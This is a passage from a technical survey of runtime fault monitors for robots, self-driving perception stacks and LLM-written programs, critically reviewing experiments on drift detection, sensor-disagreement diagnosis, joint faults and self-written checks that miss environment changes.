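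Under linear drift, all three families almost never fired below a certain intensity and almost always fired slightly above it. The next table gives the range of this threshold, ε*, across the settings of the z-score detector. The last column multiplies ε* by 700 to give the offset that a drift at the threshold would reach by the end of a full run.

| Robot | Normal prediction error | Threshold ε* | Offset after 700 steps |
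|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |

A more accurate world model did not make the monitor more sensitive to slow drift. Hopper had by far the smallest normal error, yet it needed the fastest drift to trigger an alarm. In HalfCheetah, enlarging the network from the smallest size to the largest cut the normal error from 0.254 to 0.145, but the threshold for detecting drift hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the z-score, which divides the error by its normal spread, because that spread shrinks along with the error.

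For a single robot, a formula based on the detector's settings explained between 78 and 97 per cent of the variation in the threshold, depending on the robot. One formula for all four robots explained only 45 per cent. A tester therefore can't apply a threshold measured on one robot to another.

A sharp threshold is not very surprising, since any alarm with a fixed limit will go from rarely firing to nearly always firing as a fault gets larger. Where the threshold falls also depends on the length of the run. With 1,400 drifting steps instead of 700, a drift half as fast would reach the same offset, so some of the drifts that Hong counts as absorbed might have set off an alarm later. The size of the offset when the alarm fires would be more useful to report, because it can be compared with the error the controller tolerates.

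Unlike the drift in the range example, these drifts eventually set off alarms, probably because the robots' observations include positions as well as velocities, so a false velocity becomes inconsistent with the other readings. The range monitor had only the last range and a fixed speed for comparison. The drifting readings also go to the policy, which may push the robot into movements that were rare in the world model's training data.

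### Why periodic drift went undetected

Hong reports that detection rates under periodic drift were indistinguishable from zero for all robots and detector families, even at the highest intensity. Hong concludes that the drift leaves no trace in the prediction error, because its positive and negative halves cancel out over each cycle.

Cancellation is a doubtful explanation, because the prediction error is a squared distance computed separately at each step. If an offset of +0.5 makes the prediction worse, an offset of −0.5 usually will too, and the squared errors cannot cancel. The percentile detector would not average out the offsets either, because its window covers only a twentieth of a cycle.

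The two kinds of drift also differed greatly in size. At ε = 0.01, the linear drift reaches an offset of 7 after 700 steps, while the periodic drift never exceeds 0.01. As confirmation, Hong compares the two at this intensity in HalfCheetah, where linear drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to 201.6 times its normal level and periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. But the linear offset had grown to as much as 700 times the largest periodic one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the oscillation.

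The size of the offset explains all of the detectors' silence at low intensities and perhaps all of it in Hopper, but not all of it at ε = 0.5. At that intensity, the periodic offset reached 0.5, whereas the most sensitive settings in the other three robots had detected linear drifts that ended at 0.21 or less. The periodic offset also stays above 0.21 for about 36 steps in each half cycle, which should be long enough for most of the detectors. Perhaps a steady offset keeps pushing the robot further from its normal gait, while an alternating one gives it time to recover.

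To find out, a tester would need to give the periodic drift the same maximum offset as the linear one and try several frequencies, since Hong tried only one. Until someone runs that test, the result is a good reason to include oscillating faults in a campaign, but it does not show that monitors based on prediction error generally miss them.

### Falls before the alarm and alarms without a fault

Hopper usually fell over before any detector fired, a pattern Hong calls "collapse before awareness". It fell in more than 99 per cent of runs at nearly all drift intensities. At ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. Only much stronger drifts made a detector fire before the fall.

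According to Hong, the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data, and the robot did not stay upright that long. This explanation fits the variance detector, which has a window of 50 steps. But the percentile detector needs only five steps, so it had time to fire. It did not, which suggests that the prediction error was still within its normal range when the robot lost its balance. If so, a faster detector of the same kind would not have helped.

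Hopper fell in about half of the runs even when the drift was close to zero. Under the scoring rules described earlier, a tester could not attribute every fall to the drift, and would need golden runs to estimate how many it caused.

Walker2d had the opposite problem. Depending on the setting, its detectors fired in 12 to 44 per cent of runs with almost no drift. Hong corrected for this with the formula

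corrected rate = (raw rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For example, if a detector fires in 72 per cent of drifting runs and 44 per cent of undisturbed ones, the corrected rate is 0.28/0.56, or 50 per cent. After the correction, all settings of the z-score detector gave roughly the same threshold, about 0.002. The correction helps compare detectors but removes no false alarms, so a robot that stopped at each one would still stop in at least one run in eight.

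These false alarms are hard to reconcile with the result for periodic drift. A detector that fires in 12 per cent of nearly undisturbed runs should fire about as often by chance under a weak periodic drift, but Hong reports practically no detections in Walker2d. Hong does not explain the difference. The two experiments may have used different detector settings, or Hong may have subtracted the false alarms in one of them.

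Hong also measured false alarms at ε = 0.0001 instead of zero. In Ant, this intensity is at the lower end of the threshold range, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. Golden runs with no drift would have avoided the problem.

### Separating faulty data without raising the alarm

A prediction error can contain clear evidence of a fault and still not set off an alarm in time. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a learned policy lands a spacecraft. They made 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, which left at most 334 steps for an alarm.

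One of the detectors uses prediction error directly. Several neural networks each predict a range of possible next states, and the detector measures the distance from the observed state to the closest sampled prediction. Its alarm threshold is the largest error on clean data reserved for calibration.

Mittag and colleagues first measured how well each detector's scores separated faulty from clean data, without setting a threshold. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulted run is higher than one from a clean run at the same stage. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The prediction-error detector had the highest average AUROC of the eight, 0.874, but it was also the slowest to raise an alarm. The table shows the four faults on which it had the highest AUROC of all the detectors.

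| Fault | AUROC of the prediction-error detector | Its average delay, in steps | Shortest average delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements suddenly too large | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements gradually growing too large | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
| Observations arrive late | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |

A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so the average of 326 for the gradual fault means that the detector raised no alarm in most runs. For example, nineteen runs without an alarm and one with an alarm after 176 steps would give the same average.

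The detector misses these faults largely because its threshold is cautious, but lowering the threshold would cause many false alarms. To flag 95 per cent of the time steps affected by the gradual fault, the detector would also have to flag 49 per cent of clean ones. For late observations, it would have to flag 85 per cent of clean ones. Each delayed observation looks plausible on its own because it is a normal state that the spacecraft was in a few steps earlier.

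The short delays in the last column should also be read with caution. For late observations, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.533, hardly better than chance. Even a detector that fires at random will fire soon after a fault begins, so a short delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) is a classic method for finding slow changes. It adds up deviations from normal, so many small errors can eventually set off an alarm. In the range example, it would catch the drift. It has done poorly on learned world models so far. In Hong's experiments, CUSUM fired in more than 95 per cent of drift-free runs because normal prediction error rises and falls over a run. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, it had an average AUROC of 0.495.

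### Early detectors that worked on camera images

SelfOracle, the early detector that flags images its autoencoder reconstructs poorly, required the same choice of threshold. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested it in Udacity's driving simulator. They changed the daylight and added rain, snow and fog while neural networks steered a car around three tracks. An alarm had to come at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

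With a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of normal driving, the best version warned of 77 per cent of these events. At 1 per cent, it warned of 56 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the 77 per cent figure with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but the detailed results do not support this combination.

Another version was a true prediction-error detector, since it predicted the current image from the preceding ones. Across all possible thresholds, it separated dangerous from normal stretches slightly better than the others. As on LunarLander, though, its score was informative but seldom exceeded the thresholds the researchers set. At the two they used, it caught only 10 and 4 per cent of events, with almost no false alarms in normal conditions.

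Stocco and Calzana also averaged the score over several frames so that one odd image would not set off an alarm. Like the rule of three successive errors, averaging hides short faults. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports the criticism that SelfOracle takes no account of what happens inside the driving network. SelfOracle also flagged fewer dangerous frames than EvoEye's monitor in the comparison described earlier.

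*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector meant to identify the cause of an alarm as well as raise it. In the paper's CARLA example, a car steered by a network trained in light rain hit a side wall in heavy rain. The detector uses a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder that tends to store separate features of an image, such as rain and brightness, in separate variables. An unusual value in the variable for rain suggests that rain is the problem, and the car can switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar.

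Their detector compares each image with the training data and with the images just before it. A sudden change in brightness should stand out in the second comparison until all the recent images have the new brightness, much as the range monitor flags the 4-metre jump for only one frame. The comparison with the training data can keep flagging the brightness for as long as it lasts.

### Using surprise to decide which sensor to ignore

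The detectors described so far only raise an alarm. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, uses surprise to choose which sensors a simulated vehicle should trust. The vehicle uses DreamerV3, a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next state and then corrects it with the sensor data. The size of the correction is the Bayesian surprise. When the surprise is unusually high, the program tries leaving out different sensors and keeps the combination of sensors that gives the least surprise.

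If a world model had always received every sensor during training, leaving one out would itself cause surprise, so the researchers hid randomly chosen sensors during training. They also used a shortcut instead of trying every combination of sensors, and report that it performed about as well as the full search.

The tests used CARLA and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The faults included noise, glare, blocked views, colour fringes and delays. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed at once while the car handled a stop sign, a right turn or a four-lane road. The vehicle that rejected surprising sensors generally kept a higher score than the others as more sensors failed. A vehicle that had also trained with missing sensors but could not choose which to ignore did worse, so the choice of sensors seems to matter in addition to the training.

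In all of these runs, at least one sensor stayed intact. But fog or a power fault might affect every sensor, and then even the least surprising combination of sensors could be wrong. The program might also select a sensor whose false readings happen to match the prediction, such as a frozen camera on a straight, empty road.

The method also treats surprise mainly as a sign of a bad sensor, although the world may have changed. If a pedestrian steps out and only the front camera captures them, that camera causes the most surprise, and the program could reject the one sensor that is right. Testing for this would require clean sensors and sudden events. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured how well the vehicle performed its task and, in Safety Gymnasium, how often it acted unsafely. They did not count correct and false rejections, so their results do not give a rate of missed alarms.

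For vehicles with a single camera, the program instead rejects an image if the world model's reconstruction of it is more than five standard deviations worse than normal. It then drives on the world model's own predictions until it accepts an image again. The reconstruction doesn't use the history of the drive, so this check resembles SelfOracle more than a prediction-error detector, and it would probably accept a sharp but outdated image.

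This rule gave the best scores on CARLA's four-lane road under every type of corruption tested. For every method compared, corrupting a larger share of the images did more harm than corrupting each image more strongly. A vehicle can drive on predictions for a few frames, but the predictions become less accurate the longer it goes without a good image.

### When noise hides the prediction error

Noise largely determines how small an error a monitor can detect. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis et al., 2026) measured its effect on a physical robotic crane. Human operators made 240 runs with a hanging load. Nothing went wrong in 80 runs, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and one of the three motors lost between a quarter and all of its speed in 120.

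The researchers recorded every run in two ways at once. Motion-capture cameras and the crane's own sensors gave very accurate estimates, while ordinary external cameras alone gave much noisier ones. Since both recordings covered the same events, any difference in detection must come from the quality of the estimates.

Detectors were scored by average precision, and a random signal scored 0.17. An alarm on a faulty run counted only if it came during the fault.

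| Detector | Accurate estimates | Noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, physics simulator | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Prediction error, recurrent network | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Prediction error, transformer | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Strongest earlier method | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE, transformer version | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The three detectors that used only prediction error lost 44 per cent of their average precision on the noisy data. The noise makes large errors common in normal operation, so the threshold has to rise, and the errors caused by a weak motor no longer reach it. A larger expected spread in the Kalman filter has the same effect.

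AWARE adds another signal by using a neural network to estimate properties of the crane, such as the strength of its motors, from the last 64 time steps (3.2 seconds). It raises an alarm if either the estimated properties or the prediction error departs too far from normal. Because the estimate draws on a longer stretch of data, random noise affects it less. On its own, this signal scored 0.76 with accurate estimates and 0.69 with noisy ones.

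Prediction error was much better at detecting a brief, violent blow to the load, while the estimated properties were better at revealing a motor that had lost a quarter or half of its speed. With noisy data, AWARE also identified the faulty motor in 88 per cent of cases. But its estimates took about four seconds to settle after a fault, which would be too slow for many road hazards.

AWARE's world model normally predicts how a healthy crane would move. When Beddow and colleagues had it use the latest estimate of the crane's properties instead, the average precision of its prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 on accurate data and from 0.59 to 0.50 on noisy data. The model had adapted to the weak motor and predicted its slow movements correctly, so its prediction error was smaller. This matters for gradual faults, because a monitor that keeps updating its model of normal behavior can adapt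 to a fault and miss it. A fixed reference avoids this, but harmless changes, such as moving a robot to different terrain, may then cause false alarms.

The faults in this study were in the crane, and the researchers removed runs in which something blocked a camera or a marker left its view. The results therefore show how poor perception hides other faults, but not how AWARE would respond to a fault in perception itself. If the cameras reported three quarters of a motor's true speed, AWARE might well raise an alarm, but it would probably attribute the fault to the motor.

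## When monitors that compare independent sources fire and when they stay silent

Monitors based on prediction error miss a mistake that perception repeats in every frame, but a second source of information can expose it. If the camera's object detector never reports a stopped vehicle, its object list differs from the lidar's as soon as the lidar's detector reports the vehicle, and that difference can set off an alarm.

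A monitor that compares two sources can catch an error in one only if the other does not have the same error. The two sources can be different sensors, different networks that read the same sensor, or one network that reads two versions of the same image. The more parts the sources share, the more faults can affect both.

### From failed tests to the faulty part

When two sources disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine many comparisons in a "diagnostic graph" to work this out. They build and use it in four steps:

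1. Draw the perception system as a network of modules, such as the camera's object detector, and outputs, such as its list of obstacles.
2. Give each module and output a set of possible faults. An obstacle list, for example, can miss an object or contain a phantom, put an object in the wrong place, or give it the wrong class.
3. Add tests that compare outputs. Each test passes or fails, and it is linked to the faults that could make it fail.
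4. Search for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test.

The last step is a small optimisation problem:

minimise Σᵢ fᵢ, subject to Σ_{i ∈ S(t)} fᵢ ≥ 1 for every failed test t

Here fᵢ is 1 if fault i is present and 0 otherwise, and S(t) is the set of faults that test t can reveal. Further constraints connect modules to outputs, so a wrong output implies a fault in the module that produced it.

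This version ignores tests that pass, because two wrong outputs can agree, and it treats every failed test as evidence of a real fault. Antonante and colleagues therefore offer a probabilistic version, called a factor graph, which learns from data how often each test misses a fault or fails when there is none. It then searches for the most probable combination of faults, and can treat a failed test as a false alarm.

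### What three sources can settle

Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detector that produces a list of obstacles. A pedestrian stands ahead, within range of all three sensors, and the monitor compares every pair of lists.

| Fault | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
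| Camera misses the pedestrian | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
| Camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar |
| Camera places the pedestrian 4 m too far left, lidar 4 m too far right | Fail | Fail | Fail | Any two of the three |
| All three miss the pedestrian | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

The monitor identifies a single fault correctly. But if the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the monitor classifies the radar's detection as false because the other two sensors agree. The monitor still fires, so a car that brakes at any disagreement is safe, but a car that responds by ignoring the radar drives towards the pedestrian. The surprise-guided choice of sensors described earlier carries a similar risk. Testers should therefore score separately whether the monitor fired and whether it identified the faulty source correctly.

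A general limit explains the table. If two wrong sources can agree with each other, a monitor comparing n sources is guaranteed to identify at most (n − 1)/2 faults. It can identify one fault with three sources and two with five, provided it compares enough pairs. The guarantee also depends on how reliably the tests detect faults. Antonante and colleagues calculate that the larger graph in their experiments can identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test fails whenever any fault it covers is present. The number drops to three if a test may pass when all the faults it covers are present, and to zero if it may pass when any of them is present.

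### The Apollo experiments

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator. Camera, lidar and radar each produced an obstacle list, and a fusion module combined them into a fourth. Every 0.3 seconds, eighteen tests compared the six pairs of lists for missed or phantom objects, wrong classes, and positions more than 2.5 metres apart.

The fused list is not an independent source, because an error in the lidar list can carry over into it. The test for missed objects only checks whether two lists contain the same number of obstacles. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a phantom obstacle elsewhere in the shared field of view, the counts match and the test passes.

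The researchers built ten scenarios, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, a cyclist at a junction, two turkeys on the road, and an overturned truck modelled on the Taiwan crash. They varied the time of day and the weather. As in EvoEye, the perception system made the errors on its own, and the labels came from the simulator's true scene. The next table gives the results on 165 test samples.

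| Method | Correct on which faults were present (%) | Correct on whether there was any fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 76.67 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06 | 89.09 |
| Blame the less reliable source in each failed test | 92.39 | 89.09 |
| Blame both sources in each failed test | 84.85 | 89.09 |

The rule "fire if any test fails" was better at raising alarms than the factor graph, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. The factor graph was best at identifying faults, but it beat a fixed ranking of the sensors by less than one percentage point.

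The identification figures also look better than they are, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. For the obstacle lists alone, the factor graph was 96.72 per cent accurate. Its reported precision and recall imply that the test samples contained 146 faults out of 1,980 possible ones, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6 per cent accurate. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 faults and reported 17 that did not exist.

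Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023) add in the journal version that the random split may have put moments only 0.3 seconds apart into the training and test sets, which would favour the methods that learn from data. When a fault was present that a test should have revealed, the test fired in 76 per cent of cases with the overturned truck, 48 per cent with the cyclist and 38 per cent with the turkeys. Many of the silent tests probably occurred because both sources missed a turkey and therefore agreed with each other.

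In another scenario, which the researchers had not used for training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the factor graph raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repetitions with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

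The alarm did not last until the collision, though. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their lists matched and the monitor stopped raising the alarm until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest having the monitor predict that an object probably still exists after it leaves a sensor's view, which would combine comparing sources with prediction error.

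They tried a limited version of this by adding tests that compare successive samples, such as checking whether an obstacle had vanished. With these tests and the smallest-set method, the rule that fires on any failed test correctly identified whether a fault was present in 93.25 per cent of samples.

### Majority checks on a model car and a real one

Another group later compared perception paths on a physical vehicle instead of in simulation, though with fewer sources. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compared two object lists on a one-eighth-scale model car, one from a stereo camera and one from a lidar camera. The monitor calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and size, and checks that both lists agree on the class, distance and dimensions of every object in the zone.

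The car stood still during the monitor's tests. A wooden dummy that only the lidar camera could detect set off an alarm inside the zone but not outside it. A traffic light that both cameras could detect set off no alarm. All three results were as intended, but in no test did both sources miss the same object. If both sources' lists are empty, the monitor treats them as consistent.

Both sources also used the same type of object detector and took their distances from the lidar camera. If that camera reports a nearby pedestrian as far away, the error moves the pedestrian out of the safety zone in both lists. The monitor then compares two empty lists and stays silent.

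The monitor also takes time to respond. The sensors run at different rates, so an object that appears in only one list has to remain unmatched for a set period before it counts as an inconsistency. If that period were 0.3 seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 metres in that time. The safety zone has to extend at least that far beyond the braking distance, or the alarm will come too late.

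*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, April 2026) makes this monitor part of a larger design. Several perception models run side by side, and a majority of them must confirm each object in the safety zone before it goes to the fusion stage. A voting component excludes any model that deviates too far from the others. A second monitor uses an autoencoder or a similar network to detect scenes unlike the training data. When it detects one, the car is meant to switch to simpler software with no learned components, which groups lidar points and classifies them by size and shape.

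The majority rule is better at stopping phantom objects than at revealing missed ones. If a phantom appears in only one of the three lists, the others don't confirm it and the rule drops it. A real pedestrian whom only one model detects also goes unconfirmed. The disagreement raises an alarm, but the pedestrian may still be missing from the fused list, so safety depends on how the car responds. If no model detects the pedestrian, the lists don't disagree about the pedestrian and no alarm is raised.

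Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, a majority requires both to agree, so the test showed that the monitor can detect a disagreement but did not show that voting can resolve one.

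In the other test, a person lay on the road. The second monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the system on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer fired. The repeat test used the same kind of scene as the retraining, so it does not show how the system would handle other unfamiliar postures. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no detection rates. They had not yet tested the switch to the simpler software.

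### Comparing transformed copies of one image

A monitor can also create its own second source. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) gave a driving network each camera image twice, once unchanged and once after a simple transformation. Darkening, blurring, adding noise or changing the contrast should leave the steering angle almost the same, while mirroring the image should reverse it. The score is the difference between the expected and actual steering angles for the transformed image. The monitor smooths this score over the last ten images and fires when the result exceeds the highest value from a set of normal laps by more than 10 per cent.

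Suppose a bend requires the car to steer 10 degrees to the left, and the network always pulls 3 degrees to the right. It steers 7 degrees left for the original image and 13 degrees right for the mirrored one. The monitor compares the second angle with 7 degrees right, the reverse of the first, so the score is 6 degrees. If the network instead turns only half as far as it should, it steers 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right, and the score is zero although the car will leave the road. A darkened copy would reveal neither fault if the network gave the same steering angle for both images.

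The original and mirrored images come from the same camera and pass through the same network, so the method is weak against any fault that affects both images in the same way. If the network has never learned to recognise red cars, it will probably miss them in the mirrored image too. If the camera freezes, the monitor mirrors the old image and detects no fault.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on recordings of a small rover that followed lanes of coloured tape on two circuits. They altered the camera images with 13 filters and changed the track by covering lines, adding obstacles or shining a torch. They also used networks they had deliberately trained badly. The next table gives the percentage of recordings in which each monitor fired, with a slash between the values for the two circuits. The rover left the track in all recordings except those in the last column.

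| Fault | Mirrored image | Best SelfOracle autoencoder | Disagreement among ten networks | Mirrored image, milder fault, rover stayed on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | 35 / 65 | 17 / 27 | 31 / 37 | 50 / 8 |
| Change to the track | 44 / 56 | 18 / 11 | 11 / 11 | 22 / 44 |
| Badly trained network | 100 / 100 | 12 / 9 | 53 / 33 | 53 / 23 |

Mirroring the image was the most effective of the five transformations, with no false alarms on clean laps of the first circuit and three on the second. But on the first circuit, the monitor using mirrored images fired more often for harmless image filters than for dangerous ones. The harmless recordings lasted a full lap, which gave the monitor more time to fire. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat an alarm as a sign of danger.

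The ranking changed with the DAVE-2 driving network in the Udacity simulator. SelfOracle's best autoencoder caught every departure from the road caused by simulated weather, while mirroring the image caught 54 per cent. For badly trained networks, changing the contrast worked best, at 88 per cent, and mirroring caught 43 per cent. A designer has to choose a transformation before knowing which will work best, so the highest figure for each kind of fault overstates what one transformation would achieve.

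Ayerdi and colleagues also examined how early the alarms came. With image filters and changes to the track, the rover left the track on average 7 seconds after the fault began on one circuit and 5 seconds on the other. Every monitor performed markedly worse when the alarm had to come 1 or 2 seconds before the rover left the track. Badly trained networks drove for an average of 40 and 20 seconds before leaving the track, and MarMot performed almost as well when the alarm had to come 4 seconds early. MarMot therefore seems better suited to a network that is unreliable throughout the drive than to a sudden change in the camera image.

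### Why separate faults flatter redundancy

Injecting faults into one sensor at a time makes the test too easy for monitors that compare sensors. The result may correctly measure how the monitor handles single faults, but it gives no information about faults that several sources share.

Shared conditions can make joint failures much more common than they would be if sensors failed independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss about 1 per cent of obstacles. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that 2 per cent of driving is in fog, where each sensor misses 30 per cent of obstacles, and that each misses 0.4 per cent in clear air. Each sensor still misses about 1 per cent of obstacles overall, but both miss the same obstacle about once in 550 cases.

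A car with several sensors can tolerate most faults in any one of them, so joint faults, which affect several sensors at once, make up a larger share of dangerous faults than of all faults. Suppose 950 of 1,000 faults are single and 50 are joint. If 2 per cent of the single faults and 60 per cent of the joint ones are dangerous, there are 19 dangerous single faults and 30 dangerous joint ones. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of these single faults and 10 per cent of these joint ones detects 43 per cent of all dangerous faults, but its measured coverage would be 95 per cent if the test campaign injected only single faults.

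A campaign should therefore include faults like these:

| What the sources share | How to inject the fault | Why the monitor may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Add fog to the simulated scene and check that it affects both camera and lidar | Both detectors lose the same distant object |
| Training data | Train both networks without one kind of object, or delete that object from both lists | Both networks have the same blind spot |
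| Calibration | Rotate or shift the data from all the sensors together | Every source puts the object in the same wrong place |
| Distance measurement or clock | Corrupt the shared value before it reaches either source | Both lists contain the same error |

An error in shared calibration is easy to overlook because the sensors remain consistent with one another. The ID.3 in the Dependability Cage trial carried its lidars and cameras in one roof box. If such a box twisted by 3 degrees, an object 30 metres ahead would appear about 1.6 metres to one side. The camera and lidar would report the same wrong position, and the car might place a pedestrian who is in its lane outside the lane.

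Joint faults can still trigger the monitor, because they rarely affect two sources equally. In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs its alarm 27 metres before a stopped vehicle. Suppose that in fog the lidar detects the vehicle from 35 metres and the camera from 20. The lists begin to disagree at 35 metres, which leaves about half a second for the alarm. In thicker fog, the lidar might detect the vehicle only from 25 metres. The lists would then agree until the car had passed the 27-metre point, and even an immediate alarm would count as missed. The tester should vary the severity of the fog and record when each source loses or regains the object.

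It also helps to run each scenario four times, with no fault, with the fault in each source alone, and with the fault in both. The difference between the single-fault and joint-fault runs shows how much of the monitor's coverage depends on the sources failing separately. Deleting an object from both lists is a harsh joint fault, because a monitor that only compares those lists cannot detect the deletion. Fog or a shared gap in training gives a better estimate of how often real joint faults produce no disagreement.

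### Why imperfect diversity can still help

Even a monitor that misses most joint faults can reduce how reliable a simpler backup, such as automatic emergency braking, needs to be. Suppose perception fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the goal is at most one unhandled failure in a million hours. Without the monitor, the backup can miss at most one in 1,000 of those failures. If the monitor handles 90 per cent of them in time, the backup can miss one in 100 of the rest. With the 43 per cent coverage from the earlier example, it can miss only about one in 570, a much smaller benefit.

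The backup's failure rate has to hold for the cases that the monitor misses, and many of those will be joint faults. A backup that works well on ordinary roads could fail much more often in fog, so testers need to run it on the same joint faults that the monitor missed. The simpler software in the Dependability Cage shares no training data with the main perception models, so it could detect an object they never learned to recognise. But it uses the lidar, as one of those models does, so a broken lidar would disable both.

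## Testing checks that AI agents write for their own programs

In the campaigns described so far, people designed the monitors, and most of the faults affected perception. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested checks that AI agents had written, and changed the simulated world instead of a sensor.

Each agent uses a large language model to write a program for a recurring task. It runs the program, studies the failures and revises the code until the program scores well. The program then runs without the agent, which is faster than calling a model at every step. If the world later changes, the agent can repair the program only if something alerts it, and the program's own checks may be the only source of alerts.

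### How the test works

The tasks came from five domains. In Seaquest, an arcade game, the program steers a submarine that rescues divers. Kangaroo is another arcade game, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers as traffic changes. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the program compiles a daily report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs in the main results.

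The agent was instructed to list the assumptions behind its rules, such as what an action uses up and achieves, and to write a check for each one. At every step, each check confirms its assumption, contradicts it or is inconclusive. The program raises an alarm once a check has contradicted its assumption at least three times and more often than it has confirmed it. In AppWorld, a single contradiction is enough. The agent was not rewarded for writing good checks, because it chose which new versions of its program to keep by task score alone.

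The test then had five steps:

1. Freeze the program and its checks, and score ten episodes in the original environment.
2. Change one regularity of the environment, such as the effect of an action, in a way that leaves the task possible.
3. Score ten episodes in the changed environment with an independent evaluator. The program has failed if it keeps less than half of its original score.
4. Count the failure as missed if the checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of these episodes.
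5. Call the agent back after the failure, whether or not there was an alarm, and see if it can repair the program without being told what changed.

The alarm is therefore meant to signal danger to the task, and it is unnecessary if the program still works in the changed world. An alarm counts whenever it occurs in an episode, so the test has no deadline like the one for a braking car.

### How many failures the checks missed

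For comparison, Cao and colleagues built a general monitor. It uses 20 normal runs of each program to learn the usual range of many simple statistics, such as how often each kind of object appears, and it fires when any statistic leaves its range. In the next table, a failure is one program failing under one change, and a working case is one program that still works under one change.

| Domain | Programs | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by general monitor | Working cases with an alarm, own checks | Working cases with an alarm, general monitor |
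|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 20 | 168 | 52% | 5% | 23% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 6 | 22 | 55% | 18% | 8% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 4 | 25 | 64% | 0% | 13% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 4 | 28 | 89% | 61% | 0% | 40% |
| Craftax | 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 32% | 100% |

In the first three domains, the general monitor caught most failures and fired in at most 3 per cent of unchanged episodes. But it also fired in 52 to 69 per cent of the changed episodes in which the program still worked, so it is better at detecting changes than program failures. In Craftax it caught every failure, but this is little evidence that it can detect failures there, because it also fired on 68 per cent of unchanged days.

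A much simpler rule did well wherever the program could observe its own success. It fired when an episode's success count fell below half of the program's normal average. It missed 7 to 9 per cent of failures in the first three domains and fired in at most 11 per cent of working cases. The rule has an advantage in this test because it is almost the same as the definition of failure. However, it can fire only at the end of an episode, and it does not work in AppWorld, where the program cannot tell whether its report is correct.

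Making the agents' checks more sensitive did not solve the problem. If a single contradiction had been enough to trigger an alarm in Seaquest, the checks would have missed only 11 per cent of failures but fired in 79 per cent of unchanged episodes.

### A check that never applies

One Seaquest program had a rule for collecting divers, with a check that reaching a diver adds one to the number on board. The check produced a result only when the submarine overlapped the diver it was pursuing. One of the changes made divers turn and swim away whenever the submarine came close. The submarine kept chasing them but never reached one, so the check produced no result in any of the ten episodes. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero without triggering an alarm.

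The check was correct, since reaching a diver would still have added one. But no check covered whether the submarine could still reach a diver, and that had changed. The Kalman filter's measure of surprise has a similar gap when a tracked vehicle vanishes.

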